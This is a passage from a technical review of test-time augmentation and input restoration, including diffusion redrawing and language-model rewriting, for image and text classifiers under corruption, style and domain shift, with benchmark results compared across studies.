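| 10 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 67.3 |

With five views, even the learned policy did worse than a single prediction. With 20 it was better, but by only 1.4 points.

### What could reconcile the results

The choice of views matters. Molchanov and colleagues used the same network and images for both columns, so the 2.8-point difference at 20 views comes from the policies. Random crops and flips raised mCE in their experiment, as random AugMix views did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues used 64 views, so having too few views can't explain their result.

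But random views lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so something about ImageNet-C must also be involved. One possible cause is that its images show only the central 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping them again can remove part of the object or enlarge the rest beyond the usual size. Molchanov and colleagues kept the crop settings chosen for full-size images, and they suggest that a corrupted dataset at full resolution would give a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues describe their transformations as going "beyond cropping", so crops may have contributed to their losses as well. The CIFAR benchmarks don't have this problem, because their corrupted images are the same size as the clean ones.

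Batch normalization is another possible cause, and Medeiros blames it for losses on medical images. The ResNet-26 that gained on CIFAR-10-C uses group normalization instead, which calculates means and variances from the image itself rather than using stored values. The ImageNet networks that lost accuracy use batch normalization, but so do Molchanov and colleagues' CIFAR networks, which gained from random crops and flips. Molchanov and colleagues had, however, filled the empty edges of shifted or rotated training images with a mirrored background instead of black to keep the image statistics closer to normal.

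Differences in training explain less. The ResNet-50 of Molchanov and colleagues was trained with AugMix and RandAugment and improved with learned views, but the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did worse with random views, even though its training was similar.

Separating these causes would take a few more experiments. The most informative one would run greedy policy search on Zhang and colleagues' four networks, using full-resolution corrupted images. If random crops helped there too, the format of ImageNet-C would be the likely cause.

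### Training for robustness instead

A developer who expects noisy or blurred images can also change the training. Wang and colleagues collected published scores on ImageNet-C for versions of ResNet-50, including these:

| Method | How it works | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy search | Averages over learned views | 67.3 |
| PRIME | Trains on transformations chosen for maximum variety | 57.5 |
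| RoHL | Combines two networks trained for different types of corruption | 47.9 |

The scores come from different papers, and the networks had different scores before averaging. The network used for greedy policy search already had an mCE of 68.7 because it was trained with AugMix and RandAugment, while a standard ResNet-50 has 76.7. Averaging lowered the mCE by only 1.4 points, from 68.7 to 67.3. The special training probably accounts for most of the 8-point difference between 76.7 and 68.7.

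RoHL's score of 47.9 may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions, because its training overlaps with the benchmark. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), which introduced RoHL, describes training one of the method's two networks with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur and the other with contrast changes. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise and contrast, and its defocus blur resembles Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues found that methods with this kind of overlap can lose much of their advantage on dissimilar corruptions. RoHL also benefits from averaging its two networks, which are likely to make different errors because they are trained differently, whereas several views of an image passed through one network often lead to the same errors.

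Wang and colleagues conclude that test-time augmentation is not clearly more robust than training-time methods, and that its extra computation makes it unsuitable for systems that must respond quickly. They also write that it further improves models trained with those methods. Plain averaging over random views does not always do so, since the DeepAugment and AugMix network worsened from 53.6 to 55.2. The learned views of Molchanov and colleagues did improve such models, but they required 20 runs per image. Testing a PRIME network with and without a learned policy would show whether averaging can still correct errors when the starting model is stronger.

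### Newer models

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and few if any recent papers seem to report plain averaging on ImageNet-C. The closest recent figures are from *Panda*, which tested CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. One of the methods it compared, Zero, combines predictions from only the views on which the model is most confident. The accuracies below are for the highest corruption strength. The last column is for *Panda*'s own method, which doesn't average over views:

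| Test set | CLIP alone | With Zero | With Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 63.2% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.8% | 29.5% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 24.6% | 26.2% |

Zero improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and made almost no difference on ImageNet-C, roughly as in the older experiments. But it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, where plain averaging had helped Molchanov and colleagues' networks. Zero discards the less confident views, so plain averaging with the same model may give different results.

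The Panda method is designed to remove the effect of corruption that all views of an image share. It cuts a batch of corrupted test images into small patches and shuffles them into new pictures, which keep the noise or blur but contain no recognisable objects. It then averages CLIP's features for these pictures and subtracts a multiple of that average from the features of each original image. This improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, which suggests that part of the error comes from a corruption signal that many images share. Averaging over views of one image can't isolate that signal, because every view contains it.

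In a related finding, Bao, Deng and He (2025) showed in *Mint* that CLIP's features for different classes move closer together as corruption gets stronger. Across 76 versions of CIFAR-100, one clean and 75 corrupted, the spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. This doesn't prove that the lost spread causes the errors, since both could follow from the loss of visible detail. In their mathematical model, the spread shrinks because features have a fixed total length and the corruption takes up a growing part of it. One component of the corruption is random and could average out over views, but another is the same in every image.

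## Changes of style and domain

A pencil sketch of an elephant keeps the animal's outline but loses its grey, wrinkled skin. People still recognise it, but a network trained on photographs often fails. One reason is that standard convolutional networks tend to rely on texture more than shape, according to earlier studies cited in *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Lin, Wu and Zhang, 2025). A tissue slide from another hospital causes a similar problem when its colours differ from those in the training slides. The cells have the same shapes, but the model may have learned to rely on particular shades of pink and purple.

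Wiles and colleagues offer a way to describe such shifts. They treat an image as the product of several *attributes*. One is the label, such as elephant, and the others are nuisance attributes, such as the style, the hospital or the camera site. In the hardest case, a nuisance attribute *a* takes a value *v* in use that it never took in training:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0,\qquad p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0 .$$

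A transformation changes only some attributes of an image. Mirroring a sketch of an elephant changes the direction the elephant faces, and cropping changes its size and position. Neither changes the style, so every view is still a sketch. If the model fails because the sketch lacks skin texture, it will probably fail on most of the views.

### Paintings, cartoons and sculptures

Zhang and colleagues measured plain averaging on ImageNet-R, using the same four networks and AugMix views as in their tests on corrupted images:

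| Network | Error, single prediction | Error, averaged | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 63.9% | 61.3% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 64.5% | 62.7% | 3% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 51.0% | 4% |
| RVT*-small | 52.3% | 49.0% | 6% |

Averaging helped every network, but most of the errors remained. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error by 10.7 points, about four times as much as averaging did for the standard network.

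These figures reflect AugMix as well as flips and crops. AugMix can reduce the number of colours or change the contrast, so some views altered the style a little.

The same views made all four networks worse on ImageNet-C. The difference may be partly because ImageNet-R contains whole pictures instead of cropped ones, and because overlaying copies harms a clean drawing less than a blurred photograph. RVT*-small lost the most on ImageNet-C and gained the most on ImageNet-R, so averaging does not always harm a robust network the most.

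### Warping the image but keeping its shape

Lin and colleagues designed their views for changes of style. They reasoned that shape carries over from one style to another better than texture does, so the views should vary local details while preserving the overall shape. Their method, CI-TTA, has four steps:

1. Make 100 slightly warped copies of the image.
2. Run the model on the original and on every copy.
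3. Discard each prediction whose confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is below a threshold τ.
4. Average the remaining probabilities. If no prediction passes the threshold, use the one for the original image.

They warp the images in two ways. *Elastic deformation* draws a random shift for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. If *z* is the field of random shifts and *G* is the smoothing kernel, the value of the new image at position *u* is

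$$I'(u)=I\big(u+(G*z)(u)\big).$$

*Grid deformation* places a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image, shifts each point at random, and stretches the image to fit. Because the shifts have mean zero, neither method moves the object in a consistent direction.

The confidence filter can change the prediction to one that only a minority of views support. Suppose a two-class model predicts horse with 60% confidence on 80 views and dog with 80% confidence on another 20. The plain average gives horse 52%. With a threshold of 70%, only the 20 dog views remain, so the prediction becomes dog. This helps if the confident predictions are usually right, but the filter can't remove an error that the model makes confidently.

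### Results on PACS and Office-Home

For each test, Lin and colleagues trained a network on three styles and tested it on the fourth. The network that classified sketches had therefore seen paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. These are the accuracies on PACS with plain training:

| Test style | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 96.35% → 96.57% | 97.10% → 98.00% |
| Art paintings | 79.44% → 80.22% | 85.64% → 86.77% |
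| Cartoons | 75.38% → 75.81% | 79.27% → 79.33% |
| Sketches | 71.06% → 75.45% | 79.33% → 80.43% |
| Average | 80.56% → 82.01% | 85.34% → 86.13% |

On Office-Home, the average rose only from 63.41% to 63.64% with ResNet-18 and from 69.96% to 70.14% with ResNet-50.

They also tested five training methods intended to help with unfamiliar styles: DANN, RSC, VREx, Mixup and CORAL. Accuracy rose in all 96 comparisons, which covered these methods and plain training, both networks and every test style, but many of the gains were very small. Averaged over each dataset's four styles, the gains ranged from about 0.3 to 1.5 points on PACS and from 0.1 to 0.8 on Office-Home.

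Some averages in the published tables don't match the accuracies in their rows. The largest discrepancy is for ResNet-50 trained with CORAL on PACS. Its baseline average is listed as 85.26%, but the four accuracies average 86.26%, so the method gained about 0.5 points instead of 1.5.

Lin and colleagues' choice of settings may also have inflated the gains. They selected σ and τ separately for each pair of model and dataset, using either held-out validation images or the results of their sensitivity tests. Those tests measured accuracy on the benchmarks, so the test images would have influenced any settings chosen from them. Someone facing a new style would usually have no labelled examples for this tuning.

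The method also takes a lot of computation because it runs the model 101 times per image. With plain training, ResNet-50 got 85.34% right on PACS with one run per image, more than any of the ResNet-18 models achieved with 101. For a user who can choose the network, a larger one would improve accuracy here with less computation.

### Deformation strength and the filter

Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the warping by varying its strength, σ, without the filter, using plainly trained networks. Accuracy followed a bell-shaped curve as σ increased. On PACS, ResNet-18 rose from 80.56% without warping to a peak of 81.86% when σ was around 0.01 to 0.015, and ResNet-50 peaked at 86.11%. On Office-Home, ResNet-18 peaked at 63.53% and ResNet-50 at 70.10%. Values below 0.005 had little effect, and values above 0.02 lowered accuracy.

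The paper doesn't give the unit of σ. If it is a fraction of the image width, as is common, the best strength shifts points by only two or three pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and smoothing reduces the elastic shifts further. The useful views would then look almost identical to the original image.

The contribution of the filter depends on how the network was trained. These are average accuracies on PACS with ResNet-18:

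| Training | Single prediction | Warped views, no filter | Warped views, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.56% | 81.86% | 82.01% |
| DANN | 81.74% | 81.83% | 82.80% |
| RSC | 81.59% | 82.08% | 82.70% |
| VREx | 81.10% | 81.21% | 82.15% |
| Mixup | 81.86% | 82.36% | 83.10% |
| CORAL | 81.95% | 82.16% | 82.77% |

(The published figure for Mixup with the filter is 83.25%, but its row averages 83.10%.)

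For most of the training methods, discarding uncertain predictions mattered more than averaging over warped images. With DANN and VREx, averaging alone gained about 0.1 points, and discarding uncertain predictions added almost one point. With plain training, however, averaging produced 1.30 points of the gain and discarding added only 0.15.

The threshold made little difference. With plain training, accuracy was 81.88% at a threshold of 0.5, 82.01% at 0.7 and 81.74% at 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 was slightly worse than no filter, probably because it discarded too many correct predictions.

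Lin and colleagues did not test flips, crops or colour changes with the same filter, so their results don't establish that shape-preserving deformations work better than ordinary views.

### Why sketches gained most

Sketches account for about three quarters of ResNet-18's average gain on PACS with plain training. The network made the most errors on sketches, so there was more to correct, but that can't fully explain the difference. It made nearly as many errors on cartoons, and the method removed only 2% of those, compared with 15% of the errors on sketches.

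One possible explanation is that warping imitates the variation between sketches. Two people drawing the same elephant will bend its lines differently, so a slightly warped sketch is still a plausible sketch. A sketch also consists almost entirely of lines, so small shifts may change a larger share of what the network responds to. The errors would then vary more between views, and averaging could remove more of them. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

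The pattern may also be specific to the smaller network. With ResNet-50, the average gain across all six training methods was 0.76 points for sketches and 0.77 for art paintings. The method seems to have helped ResNet-18 mainly when the network was weak on sketches. Its six versions started with accuracies between 71.06% and 81.11%, and the higher a version started, the less it gained, with gains falling from 4.39 points to 1.71.

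Much of the apparent difference between PACS and Office-Home comes from sketches, which have their own style category in PACS but not in Office-Home. Without the sketches, the average gain on PACS for the plainly trained ResNet-18 falls from 1.45 points to 0.48, much closer to the 0.23 points on Office-Home.

The remaining difference may come from the classes. Office-Home has 65, including pens, pencils and markers, which have similar outlines, so preserving the outline doesn't help a model distinguish them. The filter is unlikely to be the main cause, because warping without it gained only 0.12 points on Office-Home.

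### Another hospital's tissue

Camelyon17 is a more practical test of a change of source. It contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. All five use the same stain, but their images differ visibly in colour, which *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) attributes to small variations in the stain and in how each hospital applies it.

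In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained on images from three hospitals had an accuracy of 96.6% on validation images from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% on images from two hospitals it had not seen. The training included random flips, but these did not prevent this drop.

Cropping carries an additional risk on this dataset because the label describes only the central 32 by 32 pixels of each 96 by 96 image, and a corner crop can leave those pixels out.

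Chen and colleagues provide a direct comparison between colour differences and orientation. They used two versions of a nine-class dataset of colorectal tissue, one with *stain normalization*, which adjusts the colours to a common standard, and one without. They then averaged predictions over the eight rotations and reflections:

| Models | Accuracy, normalized | Accuracy, not normalized | Gain from averaging, normalized | Gain from averaging, not normalized |
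|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained on tissue | 94.0% | 86.9% | 0.29 points | 0.30 points |
| Six general-purpose | 89.1% | 74.3% | 0.93 points | 0.64 points |

Leaving out normalization lowered accuracy, averaged over classes, by about 7 points for the tissue models and about 15 for the general-purpose models. Test-time averaging recovered less than one point in either case, and it did not help more when the colours varied more.

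The choice of model mattered much more than averaging. Without normalization, the tissue model Phikon lost 15.8 points, while H-Optimus-1 lost only 0.6. Averaging then raised Phikon's accuracy by 1.66 points but lowered the UNI model's by 0.38.

Views that change colour or intensity are a more natural choice for this kind of shift, but they can also lower accuracy. This happened in Wiles and colleagues' training experiments on Camelyon17 and in Medeiros's tests on small medical images.

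Chen and colleagues also tested a real change of scanner. They trained a system to classify whole slides from four of the Camelyon17 hospitals, then applied it to 100 slides from the fifth. Across six image networks, averaging over the eight orientations raised or lowered the AUROC (the chance that the system scores a random positive slide above a random negative one) by at most about 0.003.

The system combines hundreds or thousands of small patches per slide, which already averages out most errors that depend on orientation. This, rather than the unfamiliar scanner, probably explains the lack of benefit. With UNI, averaging over orientations changed the predicted class of only about 0.1% of patches. It also failed to help on a collection of prostate biopsies.

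### Cameras in the field

A shift can occur even when the equipment stays the same. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) used one underwater camera at a fixed depth in a Swiss lake. They trained classifiers on 35 classes of plankton and other objects, then tested them on images from ten separate days. A MobileNet that was 92% accurate on the ordinary test set was only 77% accurate on these images. The mix of species had changed, but the researchers attribute the drop mainly to changes in how each class looked.

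Their most robust system was 83% accurate on the new days. It averaged predictions over rotated copies of each image, which suits plankton because they can float in any orientation. But it also combined several vision transformers and used training augmentations designed for the shift, so the 83% doesn't measure how much the rotations contributed.

In the iWildCam collection of wildlife photographs, the shift is between camera sites, which differ in viewing angle, lighting, background and vegetation (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). Cropping or mirroring a photograph leaves the animal in front of the same unfamiliar vegetation. The mix of animals also differs between sites, as *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) shows for an earlier version of the collection, so a change of site brings label shift. Averaging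 over views does not correct the animal frequencies the model learned in training.

In that earlier version, a baseline network trained with random crops, flips and colour changes was only 27.6% accurate on images from cameras in another region. Few if any studies seem to report plain test-time augmentation on iWildCam, so its effect there is unknown.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes *copy-paste* augmentation, which varies the background by cutting animals out of the training photographs and pasting them onto empty scenes from other cameras. Of the 129,809 training images, 48,021 contain no animal and can serve as backgrounds. One variant uses only backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species, which avoids putting an animal in an implausible habitat.

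The same idea could in principle produce views at test time by placing a newly photographed animal in front of familiar vegetation. Unlike a flip, this would change the attribute that had shifted. But it would require an accurate outline of the animal in an unfamiliar scene, and a poor outline could cut off part of the animal or include some of the old background.

### Views that imitate a familiar scanner

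In medical *segmentation*, a model marks which pixels belong to an organ or tumour. A new MRI scanner can change the brightness and contrast of the whole image, and flipping the image doesn't undo that change. *OptTTA* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for transformations that make a test scan look more like the training scans.

Their method uses the means and variances stored in the model's batch-normalization layers, which summarise the network's internal signals on the training scans. It therefore does not need the original scans, which privacy rules may make unavailable. The method searches for transformations that bring the new scan's internal signals closer to these stored values and make the model's predictions more certain. In tests on MRI scans of three parts of the body from several centres and manufacturers, it outperformed earlier methods of both test-time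 augmentation and test-time adaptation.

This approach is more promising than flips for a change of scanner, because the views can alter the scanner's style. But neither criterion uses the correct labels, so a transformation could match the stored values and raise the model's confidence while hiding a small lesion. The approach still needs checking against labelled scans from the new machine.

More recent evidence on changes of scanner comes mainly from test-time adaptation. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image. In one test, they trained a brain-tumour model on 1,350 cases from a large international collection and tested it on 60 from sub-Saharan Africa, where the scanners, procedures and patients differed. Methods that changed the input's appearance, including some that redraw it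 with a generative model, were more stable when the differences in appearance were mild. Several methods became much worse when the centres or devices differed greatly, and no type of method was best in all conditions.

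## Restoring or rewriting the input before prediction

Transformations that undo part of a shift, like those OptTTA looks for in MRI scans, can also help with photographs and text. If a shift *c* has turned the input *x* into *c*(*x*), a restoring transformation *R* aims for

$$R(c(x))\approx x .$$

Restoration gives the classifier an input close to its training data, which reduces the shift. It lowers the average error of the views instead of relying on their spread, so it can help even with a single view.

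### A noisy picture and a low-pass filter

A *low-pass filter* keeps the coarse structure of an image and removes fine variation. A simple version replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours.

Take a picture whose pixels have independent noise with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels. It contains three features, each 60 levels brighter than its surroundings. Averaging nine pixels cuts the noise to 10 levels, but the features also lose contrast if they don't fill the nine-pixel square:

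| Feature | Contrast before | Contrast after | Contrast ÷ noise before | Contrast ÷ noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shape | 60 | 60 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Line one pixel wide | 60 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Single bright pixel | 60 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The broad shape now stands out three times as clearly against the noise. The line fills three of the nine pixels, so it fades as much as the noise does, and it also becomes three pixels wide. The single bright pixel almost disappears. A classifier that recognises foxes by their outline would probably benefit from this filter, while one that tells two bird species apart by a thin ring around the eye might do worse.

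A denoising filter only removes detail from a clean picture, and it makes a blurred picture blurrier. Sharpening can restore edges in a blurred picture, but it also amplifies noise. A fixed policy applies the same treatment to every image, while the methods below are designed to match the treatment to the image.

### Choosing the transformation with the lowest predicted loss

Kim and colleagues proposed a *loss predictor* in 2020, a second network that predicts from an image what the classifier's loss would be on each of 12 versions of it. The versions are the original, two rotations, two zooms, two levels of colour saturation, four levels of sharpness and an automatic contrast adjustment. The network learns from the classifier's measured losses on all 12 versions of each labelled training image. At test time it runs once, and the classifier runs only on the version with the lowest predicted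 loss.

*Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (2024) points out that this is a special case of weighting the views, since the versions left out have a weight of zero. These weights change from one image to the next, unlike those that Shanmugam and colleagues learned, which are the same for every image.

The predictor needs to be trained on labelled images with distortions like those in the test images. If it is trained only on clean photographs, it has no examples showing that a grainy picture needs softening.

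### Blending many transformations into one image

Picking one of 12 versions is restrictive, because the right strength may lie between two of them, or the image may need two corrections at once. Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, introduced DynTTA, which mixes the transformed images:

1. A small network looks at the test image and outputs a strength *m*ₖ and a weight *w*ₖ for each operation *k*. The weights are positive and sum to one.
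2. The system applies each operation *O*ₖ to the image at the chosen strength.
3. It adds up the resulting images, using the weights, to make a single new image:

$$\hat x=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,O_k(x,m_k).$$

4. The classifier runs once, on the new image.

DynTTA averages images instead of predictions. For a linear operation such as a low-pass filter, blending the filtered image with the original adjusts the filter's strength. For example, an equal blend gives a filter of half the strength.

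The operations include changes to brightness, contrast, hue and sharpness, 19 low-pass filters, and 19 high-pass filters (which keep fine detail and remove coarse structure). Another is URIE, a neural network that Son and colleagues built in 2020 to redraw damaged images so that a classifier can recognise them. Nearly every step is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in a strength or weight would change the classification loss. Enomoto and colleagues could therefore train the system directly on that loss, using labelled, artificially distorted images, without changing the classifier.

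They compared the three methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. In this test, the methods trained on AugMix and DeepAugment distortions and then met 19 types of corruption that had not been part of their training:

| Step before classification | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 39.57% |
| Loss predictor | 76.13% | 40.29% |
| URIE | 74.71% | 44.19% |
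| DynTTA | 76.04% | 44.87% |

URIE alone achieved most of DynTTA's gain on corrupted images. Blending it with simpler operations mainly protected accuracy on clean images, where URIE lost 1.4 points. Enomoto and colleagues found that URIE changed images by almost the same amount at every corruption severity, even when the image was clean, while DynTTA changed clean images least.

On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, blending transformations also outperformed choosing among them when both methods used the same 12. DynTTA, limited to the loss predictor's transformations, was 2.5 points more accurate on corrupted images than the loss predictor.

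The gains depend on what the enhancement network was trained on and on how robust the classifier already is. On the bird photographs, DynTTA raised accuracy by 3.4 points when trained with AugMix, and by 9.6 points when trained on 15 corruption types and tested on four new ones from the same families. These figures are only roughly comparable because the test sets differ, and on ImageNet the corresponding gains were almost equal, at 5.3 and 5.5 points. When the bird classifier had also been trained with AugMix, the AugMix-trained DynTTA added only 0.6 points.

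DynTTA also helped with changes of style. Enomoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on one PACS style at a time and tested it on the other three, which is harder than training on three styles and testing on one. DynTTA raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 61.0%. On ImageNet-R it added 1.3 points, about half the gain Zhang and colleagues got there with plain averaging.

The blend weights can also guide retraining. If DynTTA applies a strong low-pass filter to a set of images, they probably contain too much fine variation, so the developer can add high-pass-filtered images to the training data. Enomoto and colleagues used a small sample of each new PACS style to choose such augmentations, then retrained the classifier. It reached 62.1%, compared with 58.6% using AugMix's standard set. Retraining this way worked slightly better than running DynTTA at test time, and it adds no computation per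 image.

### Regenerating the image with a diffusion model

A developer who cannot guess what the corruption will look like can instead train a model of clean images. In DDA, the method of Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, a diffusion model trained on the same source as the classifier redraws each test image. It needs no corrupted examples and no advance data from the new setting. There are four steps:

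1. Add random noise to the test image. After *N* steps of noising, the image is

$$x_N=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon ,$$

where *x*₀ is the test image, ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_N falls from near 1 towards 0 as *N* grows.

2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise a little at a time. It has learned from clean images, so the detail that it fills in tends to look like theirs.
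3. After each step, compare a coarse version of the emerging picture with a coarse version of the test image, and move the picture towards a closer match.
4. Run the classifier on both the test image and the redrawn one, and average the probabilities.

The added noise hides fine corruption along with fine detail. Too little noise leaves the corruption in place, while too much may remove the information the diffusion model needs to identify the object. The comparison in step 3 reduces this second risk, so more noise can be added. On images with shot noise, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 48.7% of the redrawn images with this guidance and 19.5% without it. *GDA* (2024), a later diffusion method, starts with the same noising and denoising procedure.

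Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Swin and ConvNeXt are newer kinds of image network, and "T" and "B" stand for their small and large versions:

| Network | Corrupted image | Redrawn image | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
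| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

For ResNet-50, restoration alone accounts for nearly all the gain. The two large networks are less accurate on the redrawn image than on the corrupted one, yet averaging their predictions on both adds about four points. ConvNeXt-T is equally accurate on both versions and still gains 4.9 points from averaging, so it must often misclassify different images in the two versions. A diffusion model can therefore help by providing varied views even when it restores images poorly.

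The setting of the coarse comparison shows how much a restorer depends on the type of damage. A larger scale factor *D* makes the comparison coarser. These are ResNet-50's accuracies on the redrawn images alone:

| Corruption | *D* = 2 | *D* = 4 | *D* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 50.4% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 22.2% | 32.3% | 41.6% |
| Frosted glass | 9.5% | 12.0% | 19.7% |

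Noisy images need a fairly close match to keep their detail. With elastic distortion and frosted glass, a close match probably preserves the displaced pixels too. Gao and colleagues used *D* = 4 throughout, because the best value can't be chosen for an unknown corruption.

DDA repairs fine-grained damage well but large-scale damage poorly. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on watermarked images from 47.4% to 58.3%, but it failed on fog and frost. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model treats foggy pictures as natural because ImageNet already contains some. The guidance may add to the problem, because fog remains visible in a coarse version of the image and step 3 preserves what that version shows.

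On the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues assembled, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered the accuracy of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. It is also slow, taking 13.5 seconds per image on the graphics card tested. A faster sampling method reduced this to 2.4 seconds but lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

*Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) combines diffusion restoration with classifier updates. On CIFAR-10-C, it reports beating the strongest method that changed only the input by an average of 18%, so restoration alone evidently left many correctable errors.

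### Rewriting text with a language model

Text has no obvious equivalent of a flip or a low-pass filter. Swapping words can change what a sentence means, but a language model's paraphrases are usually more faithful. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write the augmented versions of each input.

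The researchers tried two instructions. One was to paraphrase the input. The other, *in-context rewriting*, gave the model 16 texts from the classifier's training set and told it to rewrite the input as if it were one of them. The researchers drew equal numbers of these texts from each class but left out the labels. The classifier then predicted on the original and four rewrites. For BERT, a widely used text network, they averaged the five sets of probabilities.

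There were three tasks, each with one training source and different test sources:

- *Sentiment*: the classifier learned from Amazon reviews and met three other collections, including film reviews and tweets.
- *Toxicity*: it learned from comments on news articles and met three sets of hateful or misleading text. One of these, AdvCivil, contains comments altered to fool classifiers.
- *News topics*: it learned from news articles and met the test articles rewritten in the style of social-media posts.

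For comparison, the researchers also inserted words, substituted words, and translated each text into German and back. BERT's accuracies on the unfamiliar sources were:

| Views | Sentiment | Toxicity | News | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 52.05% | 53.88% | 88.57% | n/a |
| Word insertion | 51.66% | 53.11% | 88.86% | −0.29 |
| Word substitution | 51.44% | 52.70% | 88.77% | −0.53 |
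| Back-translation | 52.41% | 62.11% | 88.53% | +2.85 |
| Paraphrase | 55.24% | 64.67% | 88.97% | +4.79 |
| In-context rewriting | 57.17% | 61.06% | 89.72% | +4.48 |

In-context rewriting led on two of the three tasks, but plain paraphrasing has the higher average. O'Brien and colleagues nonetheless call in-context rewriting the best method overall.

About half of the 4.48-point gain comes from AdvCivil. Over four runs, in-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on that set from 30.5% to an average of 51.8%, and paraphrasing raised it to 63.0%. On the other two toxicity sets, in-context rewriting changed accuracy by about one point, down on one and up on the other. Nearly all of back-translation's average gain also comes from AdvCivil. An altered comment misleads the classifier through its particular wording, so almost any thorough rewording can correct the error. Correcting such errors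 is a narrower benefit than handling text from a new source.

The news task best isolates the effect of style because each post has a matching article on the same topic. BERT's accuracy was 5.9 points lower on posts than on articles, and in-context rewriting recovered 1.15 of those points. Rewriting also lowered accuracy on the ordinary articles by 0.9 points.

Like Lu and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found small gains from word edits on online comments from the training source. Insertion added 0.8 points and substitution added 1.4, but both lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar toxicity sets.

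T5, a larger text network, gained 2.66 points on average from in-context rewriting, but Falcon, a language model with 7 billion parameters, lost 0.67. This is weak evidence that larger models benefit less, because Falcon was doing little better than guessing to begin with. It got only 26% of the posts right on a task with four topics.

### Rewriting only the uncertain inputs

Four rewrites per text are expensive, and most predictions don't change. O'Brien and colleagues therefore rewrote a text only if the entropy of BERT's first prediction,

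$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y ,$$

was above a threshold. Entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. They set the threshold on labelled texts from the training source, so it required no labels from the new ones.

With in-context rewriting, this reduced the number of texts to rewrite by an average of 57.74%. The average hides a large difference between tasks:

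| Task | Texts rewritten | Gain if all are rewritten | Gain with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.5% | 5.12 points | 4.33 points |
| Toxicity | 66.5% | 7.18 points | 4.45 points |
| News | 3.8% | 1.15 points | About half |

The threshold reduced accuracy most on Toxicity, possibly because BERT misclassifies some of the altered comments with high confidence. Those predictions have low entropy, so the system never rewrites the comments. Generating fewer versions of each text can also save computation, since the gain from language-model rewrites mostly levelled off after two.

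### Where the knowledge of the shift comes from

Restoration complicates Adhikarla and colleagues' claim about known factors. BERT doesn't need information about tweets if another model can turn them into text that BERT handles well. The shift can still count as partly known, but much of the necessary information is now in the model that makes the views.

Enomoto and colleagues provide some evidence of this by training DynTTA with one classifier and using it with another. A version trained with DeiT, a vision transformer, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted bird photographs by 4.8 points, half the gain from a version trained with ResNet-50 itself. The gain that carried over must reflect something about the corruptions that is useful to both classifiers.

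The diffusion model, by contrast, is trained without deliberately corrupted images. It learns the source data in detail and moves every input towards it. This explains both why DDA can remove damage that nobody anticipated and why it does not remove fog.

With text, the obvious question is whether to keep the classifier at all. O'Brien and colleagues gave Stable Beluga the three tasks directly:

| Task | BERT alone | Stable Beluga alone | BERT with in-context rewriting |
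|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.05% | 50.63% | 57.17% |
| Toxicity | 53.88% | 71.76% | 61.06% |
| News | 88.57% | 80.50% | 89.72% |

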